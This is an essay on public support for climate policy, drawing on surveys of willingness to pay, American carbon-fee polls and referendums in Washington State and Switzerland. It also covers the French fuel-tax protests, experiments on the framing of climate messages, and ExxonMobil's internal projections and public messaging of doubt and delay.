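*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey conducted in 2021 and 2022 of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which together produce 96 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Interviewers asked people whether they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and asked those who refused whether they would contribute less.

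Worldwide, 69 per cent agreed to the full 1 per cent, another 6 per cent to a smaller amount, and 26 per cent to nothing, while 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. The share willing to give 1 per cent ranged from 30 to 93 per cent across countries. It averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth, so people were least willing to give where emissions are generally highest.

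Interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would contribute. The average guess was 43, while the real figure was 69, and Our World in Data notes that people underestimated one another in every country surveyed. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point increase in the chance that they would say they would contribute themselves. The guess may not cause the willingness, since generous people may assume that others are generous too. If it does, correcting the whole 26-point error would add about 12 points to support.

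### American polls that name a price

AP-NORC (2025), an American polling centre, runs surveys funded by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. It asks people to suppose that Congress is about to impose a carbon fee that would add a certain amount to their household's monthly spending on electricity, heating and fuel. Each person is randomly given one of six amounts. The table shows the percentage in favour each year, and the percentage against in 2025.

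| Extra cost a month | For, 2021 | For, 2023 | For, 2024 | For, 2025 | Against, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 52 | 38 | 45 | 38 | 40 |
| $10 | 35 | 31 | 37 | 30 | 42 |
| $20 | 37 | 29 | 34 | 29 | 42 |
| $40 | 32 | 27 | 29 | 24 | 48 |
| $75 | 27 | 22 | 25 | 18 | 53 |
| $100 | 31 | 21 | 25 | 22 | 47 |

EPIC (2025) highlighted the fall in support for the $1 fee since 2021. But support had already fallen to 38 per cent by 2023, and only 228 people answered the $1 question in 2021, so sampling error alone could have moved the 2021 figure by six or seven points. The longer record is also uneven. In the first survey, in 2016, 57 per cent accepted a $1 fee and 39 per cent a $10 fee, according to CBS News' *Americans willing to pay to fight climate change (but only a little)*. Support for a $100 fee more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, EPIC reported at the time, but later fell.

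AP-NORC carried out the newest survey in July 2026. Most people were still unwilling to pay a monthly fee, and the average amount Americans would pay was about $29 a month, according to EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026). That is the lowest figure in ten years after adjusting for inflation, though almost unchanged from $30 in 2025 without the adjustment.

A minority accounts for most of the $29 average, which is how it can be that high when most people do not support even a $1 fee. In 2025 about a fifth of people accepted a fee of $75 or $100. If that fifth paid $100 each and everybody else paid nothing, the average would already be $20.

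Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters how much they would pay each year in taxes and higher costs to reduce climate change. Thirty-eight per cent answered "nothing", and 24 per cent chose amounts from $250 to $2,500. Since $250 a year is about $21 a month, the 24 per cent is close to the 29 per cent who supported AP-NORC's $20 monthly fee.

### Why the two kinds of survey disagree

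The size of the payment cannot explain the difference in support. In the richest countries, 62 per cent of people would give 1 per cent of their income, which is about $70 a month for the median American household. Only 18 per cent of Americans supported a fee of $75.

The answer options explain a little of the gap between the two surveys' results. Andre and colleagues required a yes or a no, while AP-NORC let people say they neither supported nor opposed the fee, and 29 per cent of those shown the $75 figure did so. If these people had been forced to choose and had split evenly, support for the fee would have been about a third.

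The wording probably explains more. A contribution to fight global warming sounds voluntary, and the phrase implies that the money will do some good. AP-NORC's question mentions Congress and household bills but not where the money would go, which people seem to care about. In 2021, half of Americans said they would pay at least $1 a month to clean up communities affected by air pollution, and 60 per cent said so when told the community was poor (AP-NORC 2021).

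Americans would much rather charge companies for carbon emissions than pay directly themselves. In 2025, 56 per cent supported a tax on the carbon that companies emit, and in 2026 EPIC reported that 62 per cent thought companies should pay one. Neither question specified how much companies would pay. Companies would pass much of such a tax on to their customers, so some people seem to accept a cost hidden in prices while rejecting a similar cost on their own bill. Governments have likewise found it easier to keep carbon prices on industry than on petrol.

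People may also promise more than they would actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. In *The Demand for Climate Protection* (2013), Andreas Löschel, Bodo Sturm and Carsten Vogt let residents of the German city of Mannheim spend real money on EU emission permits, which the researchers then cancelled to reduce the amount companies could emit. Residents were willing to pay about €12 per tonne on average, but at least half would pay nothing. This may understate how many people would accept a tax, because a single buyer makes almost no difference to the climate and a tax would make everyone else pay too.

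Hypothetical answers are still somewhat informative. Andre and colleagues checked their question against an earlier experiment in which about 2,000 Americans could divide a sum of money between themselves and a climate charity. Those who said they would contribute 1 per cent of their income gave 43 per cent more to the charity than those who said they would not. But participants were giving away money the researchers had offered them, which is easier than giving up part of one's wages every month.

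In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical and real payments across 28 studies of many different goods. Hypothetical payments were typically 1.35 times the real ones, though many times higher in a few studies. A bias of the typical size would not turn 18 per cent support into 62 per cent, so the wording and the missing information about who pays probably matter at least as much.

### What supporters of a policy believe

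In *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Adrien Fabre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries to find out why people support climate policies. The survey covered a ban on petrol and diesel cars, a carbon tax that returns the money to households, and public investment in green infrastructure. People tended to support a policy if they believed it would cut emissions, would not hurt poorer households and would not leave their own household worse off.

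These beliefs could be excuses, since someone who dislikes taxes may call a carbon tax useless and unfair without having thought about whether it is. The researchers therefore showed some people a video about the effects of climate change, some a video explaining how the policies work and who would benefit, and some both. A control group saw neither. The video about the policies raised support substantially in many countries. The video about the effects of climate change did little by itself, which counts against the view that people refuse to pay because they have not grasped the danger.

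Magnus Bergquist and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of studies from 33 countries found that beliefs about fairness and effectiveness were the best predictors of support for climate taxes and laws. Knowledge of climate change was a much weaker predictor.

Some voters care more about who proposes a carbon tax than about who receives the money. The same 20-country interviews covered a carbon tax on high emitters that would fund monthly payments to low emitters. About half of Americans supported it, but support was 75 per cent among Biden voters and 26 per cent among Trump voters, according to The Daily Climate's *Global support grows for carbon tax that also reduces poverty*.

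### Votes in Washington State and Switzerland

Referendums avoid hypothetical bias because the winning side's choice takes effect. Washington State and Switzerland have held several votes on climate measures that differed widely in design.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2016 | A carbon tax of $15 a tonne, soon rising to $25, with the money going to tax cuts and low-paid workers | 41% |
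| Washington, 2018 | A carbon fee of $15 a tonne, rising every year, with the money going mostly to clean energy | 43% |
| Washington, 2024 | Repeal of the state's carbon market | 38% |
| Switzerland, June 2021 | A higher ceiling for the levy on heating fuels, from 120 to 210 francs a tonne, and a charge on air tickets | 48% |
| Switzerland, June 2023 | A legal target of net zero by 2050, with 3.2 billion francs of subsidies and no new charges | 59% |
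| Switzerland, February 2025 | A duty to bring the economy within the planet's natural limits in ten years | 30% |
| Switzerland, November 2025 | A 50 per cent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs, to pay for climate policy | 22% |

Economists liked Washington's 2016 proposal because it returned the money through cuts to other taxes. Several environmental and labour groups refused to support it, partly because they wanted the money spent on clean energy and poor communities, and state officials predicted that it would cause a budget shortfall. The 2018 proposal included much of what those groups had asked for. Oil companies paid for most of a $31 million campaign against it, and voters rejected it by a margin similar to that in 2016.

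Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor studied both votes in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2023). They estimated that the campaigns reduced support by about 20 percentage points, so a poll taken before a campaign can badly overstate support. Political ideology accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in votes between precincts. Conservatives preferred the 2016 version and liberals the 2018 one, which may be why changing how the revenue would be used gained so little support overall. The researchers thought voters in the average precinct voted no because they did not want higher energy prices.

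The state legislature then created a carbon market without a referendum. The market started in 2023 and raised petrol prices, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote on repealing it. In 2024, 62 per cent voted to keep it. Supporters had far more campaign money than opponents, and the market was by then funding buses, ferries and other projects that residents would have lost. Voters also tend to prefer whatever already exists. Even so, the state's voters had twice rejected a carbon charge, and they chose to keep this one after it had raised petrol prices.

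The first two Swiss votes suggest that a target is much easier to pass than a charge. The 2021 law would have imposed new charges and returned much of the money to residents. The government and most large parties supported it, but opponents campaigned on what it would cost motorists and tenants, and it lost by about three percentage points. Two proposals to restrict pesticides were on the ballot that day and drew many farmers and other rural voters to the polls, which may have decided the result. Two years later, after the government had removed the new charges and added subsidies, voters comfortably approved a target of net zero by 2050.

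Switzerland continued to price carbon after the 2021 defeat. Its existing levy on heating fuels rose to 120 francs a tonne in 2022, one of the highest carbon prices in the world. Households get part of the revenue back through lower health insurance bills, though many do not know this.

The inheritance tax put to voters in November 2025 would have cost almost all of them nothing, but it won far less support than the 2021 law. Opponents warned that rich people would leave the country and take their other tax payments with them. People evidently do not accept a climate measure just because someone else will pay for it.

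### The French fuel-tax protests

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 a tonne and raised it to €44.60 by 2018. The government planned to raise the carbon tax to €55 in January 2019 and to increase the tax on diesel to bring it closer to the tax on petrol. On 17 November 2018 more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. After three weeks of sometimes violent protests, the government cancelled the increase.

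Many protesters lived in small towns and rural areas where people need a car to get to work. Most of the money from the tax went into the general budget, and the government had recently replaced France's wealth tax with a much narrower tax on property. To the protesters, commuters seemed to be paying for a tax cut for the rich. Their demands soon grew beyond fuel to include higher wages and citizens' referendums.

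In early 2019, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people in France on a carbon tax that would return all the revenue in equal payments to every adult (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). Seventy per cent rejected it and only 10 per cent approved. About 70 per cent of households would have gained from the tax, but only about one person in seven expected to. When the researchers gave people an estimate of their own gain or loss, opponents of the tax tended to dismiss estimates that they would gain, which suggests that a fairer design wins little support when people distrust the government.

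### Whether concern has slipped

In July 2026, most American adults still thought that climate change was happening and that human activity caused it, as they had in recent years (Labow, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, 2026). That February, nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes (YouGov, *Nearly half of Americans think they will see catastrophic impacts*, 2026).

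There are some signs that the subject has become less of a priority. In AP-NORC's surveys, the share of Americans who called energy policy very or extremely important to them fell from 58 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, while the share for the economy hardly changed. AP-NORC also reworded one of the answer options, which may account for some of the fall. In 2025, 47 per cent called climate policy very or extremely important, compared with 80 per cent for health care and 78 per cent for the economy. About half said the same of climate policy in 2026, so the share did not fall in the year when petrol reached a record price for early September.

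Views about who is responsible have changed more. In 2019, half of Americans thought individuals had a great deal or a lot of responsibility for addressing climate change. By 2025 only 31 per cent did, while about 60 per cent said this of oil companies, large businesses and the federal government. Someone who used to hold individuals responsible and now holds companies and the government responsible may be just as worried as before but less willing to pay a monthly fee.

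### Is the risk framing to blame?

For three decades, scientists and governments have mostly described climate change as a risk. Many people are worried, but few will pay much for climate action. This would show that the risk framing has failed only if people refuse to pay because they think the danger is small or tolerable, and if stronger language would change their minds.

The American polls are hard to reconcile with this. More people expect catastrophic effects in their lifetimes than support a $1 monthly fee. If the two polls are roughly comparable, some people expect a catastrophe and still do not support paying a dollar a month to prevent it. These people already believe roughly what a politician using threat language would want them to believe.

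Distrust better explains at least some of them. Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin examined survey answers from 23 European countries in *Political trust and the relationship between climate change beliefs and support for fossil fuel taxes* (2019). The link between believing climate change is dangerous and supporting higher fuel taxes was much stronger among people who trusted politicians. A frightening speech by a distrusted leader may therefore raise people's concern without raising their support for the tax. The French response to equal payments fits this explanation well.

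The French protests and the 20-country survey also provide good evidence that people object to unfair burdens. The case that this objection fully explains the opposition is weaker, since Washington's voters rejected a proposal that included payments for low-paid workers and Swiss voters rejected a tax on the very rich.

In March 2026, 62 per cent of Americans thought the United States and other countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points from four years earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that the rise came mostly from Democrats, whose share went from 51 to 69 per cent, and that 87 per cent of Democrats wanted the federal government to do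 more. Pessimism about other countries has evidently not stopped them from wanting action at home, although Pew did not ask what they would pay for it.

The risk framing may still be partly responsible for people's reluctance to pay. It may have contributed to the distrust, for example by leaving decisions to experts, as Barquet and colleagues thought it did in four Nordic cities. A survey question about dollars a month also treats limiting warming as one good to trade off against others, as ordinary politics does. People who answer it cautiously might respond differently if a government they trusted asked everyone to make a sacrifice at the same time.

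## Experiments that change the wording of climate messages

Surveys can record how much people would pay for climate action, but not whether describing the danger differently would change their answers. Researchers test this with experiments in which people read different descriptions.

### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, a computer randomly gives each participant one of several short texts that describe the same policy or problem in different ways. Everyone then answers the same questions about their beliefs or the policies they support, and some studies also offer a chance to give money or effort. Because the texts are assigned at random, the groups reading each text, if large, will be nearly alike in politics, income and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

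In an experiment, the researchers choose the message, so the participants' earlier views can't have produced it. Comparisons of countries cannot separate cause from effect in this way. Wellmann, for example, could not tell whether Germans' environmental awareness led to alarm about the climate or resulted from it.

Experiments on wording need many participants to detect small effects. Suppose 60 per cent of 1,000 people who read that climate change is a "risk" support a fuel tax, compared with 63 per cent of another 1,000 who read that it is a "threat". The margin of error on that difference is about four points, so the true effect could be zero. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin is about 1.4 points, and the same difference would be convincing.

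### Security, health and economic messages

In two experiments reported in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) had 1,664 Americans read either the usual message, that cutting emissions would reduce climate risks, or one of three alternatives, that it would help the economy, strengthen communities or improve health. None of the alternatives raised support for government policy or willingness to act personally significantly more than the risk message did. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep risk as the main justification, since money and public attention are limited and the alternatives had no proven advantage. But only a few hundred people read each message, so the experiments could have missed a gain of several points.

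*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans, enough to detect small effects. The journal had reviewed the study plan beforehand. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. An earlier meta-analysis of American experiments, by Jacob Rode and colleagues (2021), also found a small average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of opinion. Attitudes to policy were harder to change than belief in climate change.

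An effect of a few percentage points could still decide a close vote, like the Swiss one in 2021. But participants in these experiments answered just after reading the message, and the campaigns in Washington State lowered support for a carbon charge by about 20 points.

National security messages have a mixed record. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) had 1,591 Americans each read one of ten invented news articles. Those who read the security arguments rated the national security benefit of emission cuts one point higher on a seven-point scale, but their support for making the cuts did not rise significantly.

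Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, also found no overall effect from security, human rights or environmental messages. Gainous and Merry (2021), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared three kinds of security messages and found that the one about energy dependence had the strongest effect. The effects were positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats. This partisan split may not hold for other messages, since Voelkel and colleagues found little difference between the parties.

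Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, came closest to comparing a security justification with the usual climate one. They surveyed 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Half read an introduction about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy shortages and the need to secure future supplies. The other half read about floods, droughts, food shortages and the need to avoid further climate change. Everyone then rated the same three EU proposals: nearly doubling the share of renewable energy, improving energy efficiency, and setting a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport.

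Average support was 4.79 out of 7 after the security introduction and 4.76 after the climate one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had expected the security introduction to produce more support. They had also asked people which crisis of the past decade had most changed how they saw their future. Grouping people by their answers showed effects in opposite directions that largely cancelled out.

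| Crisis that mattered most | Share of people | Effect of the climate introduction, compared with security | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 24.2% | +0.241 | +0.058 |
| Energy and the war in Ukraine | 17.4% | +0.092 | +0.016 |
| Covid-19 | 17.2% | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Immigration | 19.9% | −0.173 | −0.034 |
| The economy | 21.3% | −0.316 | −0.067 |

The contributions add up to about −0.03. A government that switches from climate to security language may therefore gain some supporters and lose about as many. The group results are less certain than the average because the introductions may have influenced which crisis people chose. The economy group, for example, included 22 per cent of those who read about security and 20 per cent of those who read about the climate, a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

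Neither introduction fits Corry's categories neatly. The security text was about energy supplies rather than survival, and the climate text described damage that had already happened. Lindahl and colleagues also averaged support across the three proposals, so we can't tell whether either introduction raised support for the energy tax, the only proposal that openly charged people. No published experiment seems to have compared describing climate change as a threat to survival with describing it as a risk to be managed, while keeping the facts and a costly policy the same.

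### "Crisis" and "emergency"

Many councils and newspapers have adopted stronger words for climate change. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024) tested ten terms, including "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "global boiling". The two experiments had 6,132 participants in total, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States. About 74 per cent were willing to act in the first and 57 per cent in the second, whichever term they read. The analysis found strong evidence that the wording had no effect.

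*If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (The Conversation, 2024) is the researchers' own account of a separate experiment with 5,137 Americans. They found no sign that "crisis" or "emergency" made people feel more urgency. The older terms "climate change" and "global warming" were more familiar and caused more concern.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) measured the effect of telling people that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, which changes the claim as well as the wording. Some of its 10,527 participants read only that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and others also read the statement about a crisis. The basic message reduced misunderstanding of what scientists think by about 0.47 standard deviations, but only slightly strengthened people's own beliefs about climate change. Adding the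 statement about a crisis made no further difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that the word "emergency" alone persuades people. They are a weak test of securitization, because swapping one term for another is not an argument for exceptional measures.

### Messages meant to frighten

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a much stronger, frightening message in a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. It used images and a text that told readers they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants read either one of eleven messages, some with a writing task, or a control passage from *Great Expectations*. Such large studies are useful because separate experiments often differ in their samples, tasks and measures, as Sinclair and colleagues (2025) explain in *Behavioral interventions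 motivate action to address climate change*.

The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, both on scales from 0 to 100. They said whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy on social media. They could also work to have trees planted, by searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each finished page earned one tree, up to eight.

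The message that raised belief most, by 2.3 points, made the effects of climate change feel closer to home. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support most, by 2.6 points. The nine policies included protecting forests and expanding public transport as well as taxes on carbon, flights and meat, so the gain may not reflect more willingness to pay. No message increased tree-planting in the main analysis, partly because half of the participants already planted all eight trees and could not plant more.

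The frightening message increased sharing of the tip the most, by 12.1 per cent. But it reduced tree-planting, and it lowered policy support among the minority of participants whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. A government that wants majority support for a costly measure may need some of those people.

The contrast probably has several causes, one being that sharing takes a few seconds while tree-planting is tedious. The tip people shared was mild and practical, so they were not simply passing on shocking news. Some may have been alarmed enough to do something and chosen sharing because it was the easiest option.

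Time may also have been a factor, because the messages that reduced tree-planting took the longest to complete and the tree-planting task came last, when people may have been running out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other messages appeared to increase tree-planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may also have felt helpless, since planting a tree can seem pointless after reading about a global catastrophe. They could not tell from the experiment which explanation was right.

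One of the five messages that did better after this adjustment presented warming as a threat to the nation's way of life and called protecting nature patriotic. McLaren and Corry had described politicians appealing to national identity to resist climate policy. The result is modest evidence that such appeals can also increase support for climate policy, although this message increased it less than the letter to a child did.

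Research on other dangers supports the idea that frightening messages should also give people something to do. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, mostly about health. Frightening messages had an average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they told people what they could do, and when the action was something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, rather than something they must keep doing. That is a problem for using fear to build support for a fuel tax that has to last for decades.

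*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to campaign or give money for climate action. The most consistently effective one stressed that acting together works and feels good.

Stressing uncertainty can weaken some warnings. In a 2011 study by Thomas Morton and colleagues, people who read about possible losses were less willing to act when the text made those losses sound more uncertain. Uncertainty did not reduce their willingness when the text emphasised that the losses might be avoided. A message that gives probabilities may therefore work better if it also describes a realistic way to improve them.

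### Opponents, repetition and time

Participants in most framing experiments read only one side, whereas politicians who propose a carbon tax can expect opponents to reply. McCright and colleagues added a 142-word passage denying climate change to half of their articles. It lowered support for emission cuts by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale for a participant of average political views. The drop was about 0.6 points for someone extremely conservative and almost zero for someone extremely liberal. The short denial had more effect on general views than most of the 300-word arguments for action. The sample was more liberal than Americans as a whole, so the average drop would probably be larger nationally.

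Bernauer and McGrath think most people have already heard so many claims about the climate that one more paragraph has little effect on their views. They call such participants "pre-treated". This would explain the small effects, but it also means that experiments today cannot show what would have happened if governments had used different language from the start.

The effects also fade. In a 2022 study of Americans conducted over several rounds, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that reading accurate science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, including among Republicans, but both effects weakened over time. Reading sceptical opinion articles afterwards weakened them further. Repetition may help, since Lindahl and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated exposure to some climate messages increased support. Even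 so, a few repetitions in an experiment are very different from hearing the same message from a government for thirty years.

### Why leaders and institutions could have other effects

There is fairly strong evidence that changing the wording of climate messages makes little difference to individuals' average support. There is less evidence on behaviour that requires sacrifice, but it gives no reason to think that alarming language would make people much more willing to give something up.

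A political leader's choice of words could matter more because supporters take cues from people they trust. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) showed 1,850 people an appeal about either the environment or national security and attributed it to different speakers, such as military or party leaders. The results suggest that an appeal's effect depends partly on who makes it. Robert Brulle and colleagues found in 2012 that American concern about climate change had followed the positions of political leaders more closely than the release of scientific information. Their study was not an experiment, so leaders may also have been following the public.

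Official language can also change policy without changing anyone's mind. For example, the EPA's endangerment finding led to limits on vehicle emissions. Official language can also affect which ministry takes charge, and this limits the policies available, since a defence ministry cannot set a carbon tax.

Institutions may also shape attitudes slowly. Common Cause Foundation's *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* argues that using a public health service teaches people to see shared costs as normal, and that this affects their support for climate policy more than any message does. The argument is plausible, but a fifteen-minute experiment cannot test it.

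## Company archives and lobbying records on doubt and delay

Fossil fuel companies have spent decades telling the public how to think about climate change, whereas people in a framing experiment read one message for a few minutes. The companies' public statements show only what they wanted people to believe, but their internal documents can also show what company scientists had told managers by a certain date, and sometimes why the managers chose a message.

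These records have gaps. Journalists uncovered many of the best-known documents in 2015, and nobody outside the companies knows how well they represent the rest of the files. A memo may reflect only one employee's opinion. Even clear proof that a company tried to delay a law does not show that it succeeded.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

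The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They checked both the predicted warming per decade and how much warming the model produced for a given amount of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases. The second check is fairer to a scientist who understood the climate but guessed future emissions wrongly. A projection passed if it differed from observations by no more than the statistical uncertainty.

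Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) passed the check on warming per decade, and 12 (75 per cent) passed the other check. Some documents gave high, middle and low versions of the same forecast. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 (83 per cent) passed the check on warming per decade.

They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming the temperature would stay the same. A model that predicted warming of 0.16°C a decade would score about 80 per cent if the world actually warmed by 0.20°C a decade. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent on warming per decade. By the same measure, the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38 to 66 per cent.

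Exxon therefore knew about as much as university and government scientists did. It kept only some of this work secret, since five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. The contrast between what the company knew and what it told the public is more damaging than the knowledge itself.

| What company scientists had concluded | What the company said in public |
|---|---|
| 1982: carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would bring 1.3°C more warming than at 450 | Chief executive Rex Tillerson, 2015: nobody really knew the difference, because "the models simply are not that good" |
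| 1979–1985: human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000 | 2004: scientific uncertainty still limited any objective measurement of the human role |
| 1977: carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years | Chief executive Lee Raymond, 1997: "prophets of doom" had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s |
| 1982–2005: staying below about 2°C would allow 0.9 to 2.6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2015 to 2100 | No known warning to investors that some oil and gas might have to stay in the ground |

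The table does not prove that anyone lied, because a chief executive can sincerely disagree with his own scientists. But a 1988 internal memo described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The company's projections were about as uncertain as those of independent researchers, and none of them included the possibility that burning fossil fuels would cause no warming.

### The organised campaign

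In 1989 oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. In 1995 its technical advisers, including a Mobil scientist, drafted a guide to climate science in which they called the basic greenhouse effect well established and impossible to deny. They also rebutted the main arguments of scientists who doubted human influence. The coalition cut the rebuttal before distributing the guide, and continued to tell politicians and journalists that the science was too uncertain to justify binding limits.

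According to notes prepared for an American diplomat who met the coalition in 2001, it had influenced President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. But officials tend to flatter their visitors, and in 1997 the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The coalition had also lobbied for that position, so it is hard to determine how much it contributed to the rejection. BP, Shell and Ford left in the years after the vote, and the coalition disbanded in 2002.

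The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, hosted a group that wrote a draft communications plan in April 1998. Staff from Exxon, Chevron and several conservative think tanks took part. The plan stated that victory would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and these had become part of "conventional wisdom". The group proposed spending several million dollars to recruit and train scientists new to the public debate, brief journalists and send material to schools. The New York Times obtained the plan that month. Nobody has established how much of it the industry carried out, but it is unusually direct evidence of intent.

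The petroleum industry also paid for estimates of what climate policy would cost. *Weaponizing economics*, by Franta, traces a group of consultants the industry hired from the 1990s to the 2010s. Their models inflated the costs of proposed policies and ignored the benefits, and the results were often presented to the public as independent research. Franta argues that this work played a key role in defeating carbon pricing and other American climate policies. His record of who paid for the studies and who used them is good evidence of a strategy, but it does not measure how many votes the strategy changed.

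President Trump used such research to help justify leaving the Paris Agreement, according to Mother Jones' *How Economists Helped Big Oil Obstruct Climate Action for Decades*. In his 2017 speech, he cited job losses from a study that two business groups had commissioned from the consultancy NERA. NERA replied that the study was not a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement. Estimating only a policy's costs is not dishonest as long as everyone who hears the figure knows that it leaves out the benefits.

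### How the arguments exploited risk

None of these strategies required anyone to deny that warming might be dangerous. Suppose scientists estimate a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion, and a policy costing $30 billion would halve that chance. The policy prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, so it is worth $20 billion more than it costs. An opponent can change that result in several ways, shown below in billions of dollars.

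| Argument | Benefit counted | Cost counted | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the full estimate) | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| "We should wait until scientists are certain." | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| "The chance may be only 4 per cent." | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| "The policy would really cost twice as much." | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| "The risk is real, but better technology will halve the cost in ten years." | 50 | 15 | +35, if we wait |

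ExxonMobil and its allies used all four arguments. Raymond wrote in 2000 that climate science was not good enough to "justify drastic measures". In a 2001 press release, ExxonMobil complained that the error bars on a famous temperature graph were huge. The industry's consultants supplied the high cost estimates. In a 2002 advertisement, the company accepted that there was a long-term risk and recommended managing it with new technology, which it expected to take decades.

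Each argument is incomplete. If the chance of disaster might be as low as 4 per cent, it might also be as high as 16 per cent, in which case the policy would be worth $80 billion. The argument for waiting does not account for emissions over the next ten years. If the delay halved the benefit to $25 billion, the cheaper policy would be worth only $10 billion more than it cost, less than the gain from acting at once.

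Good risk management does not require certainty, and the 1992 climate convention explicitly rejected that requirement. These arguments therefore misuse the method, but they are easy to make because officials who treat warming as a risk have already agreed to compare probabilities and costs. The arguments would be harder to make under the precautionary approach that Oels describes, which does not require proof before action.

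### Arguments for delay

*Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), by William Lamb and colleagues, identifies 12 arguments that justify inaction while accepting that climate change is real. It sorts them into four groups, shown here with invented examples.

| Group | Arguments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individuals should act; others emit more; others will take advantage of us | "Why should we close our coal plants when China is building new ones?" |
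| Push solutions that change little | Technology will save us; fossil fuels are part of the solution; ambitious targets are enough; only voluntary measures are acceptable | "Cleaner engines will solve this without new taxes." |
| Emphasise the downsides | Policy must be perfect first; it threatens our standard of living; it hurts the poor | "A fuel tax would hit rural families hardest." |
| Surrender | Change is impossible; it is already too late | "We can't stop it now, so we should just adapt." |

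Many of these arguments are partly true, as Lamb and colleagues acknowledge. Economists take free-riding seriously, and the French fuel tax did fall heavily on rural commuters. Someone who raises these problems to design a better tax is not trying to delay action. To distinguish such critics from people who want delay, we have to check whether the speaker supports an alternative that would cut emissions as much.

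The Nation's *Big Oil’s Delay Tactics Are the New Climate Science Denialism* reports that oil companies now use social media campaigns to present themselves as defenders of the poor and of women. It describes this messaging as more effective in many ways than outright denial. The claim is plausible, because a company can make these arguments without contradicting scientists, but it is hard to test.

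### ExxonMobil's use of the word "risk"

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found that the company had adopted risk language. They used software to compare 76 advertorials (paid articles) about climate change in *The New York Times* with the company's internal documents and scientific papers. Mobil had placed advertorials for decades, and the practice continued after Exxon and Mobil merged at the end of 1999.

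"Risk" or "risks" appeared 3 times in the advertorials from before the merger and 46 times in those from after it. The two sets are similar in length, so the company used the word about fourteen times as often after the merger. Phrases such as "climate risk" and "the risks of climate change" appeared 26 times after the merger and never before it. The company's scientists never used these phrases in the 32 internal documents.

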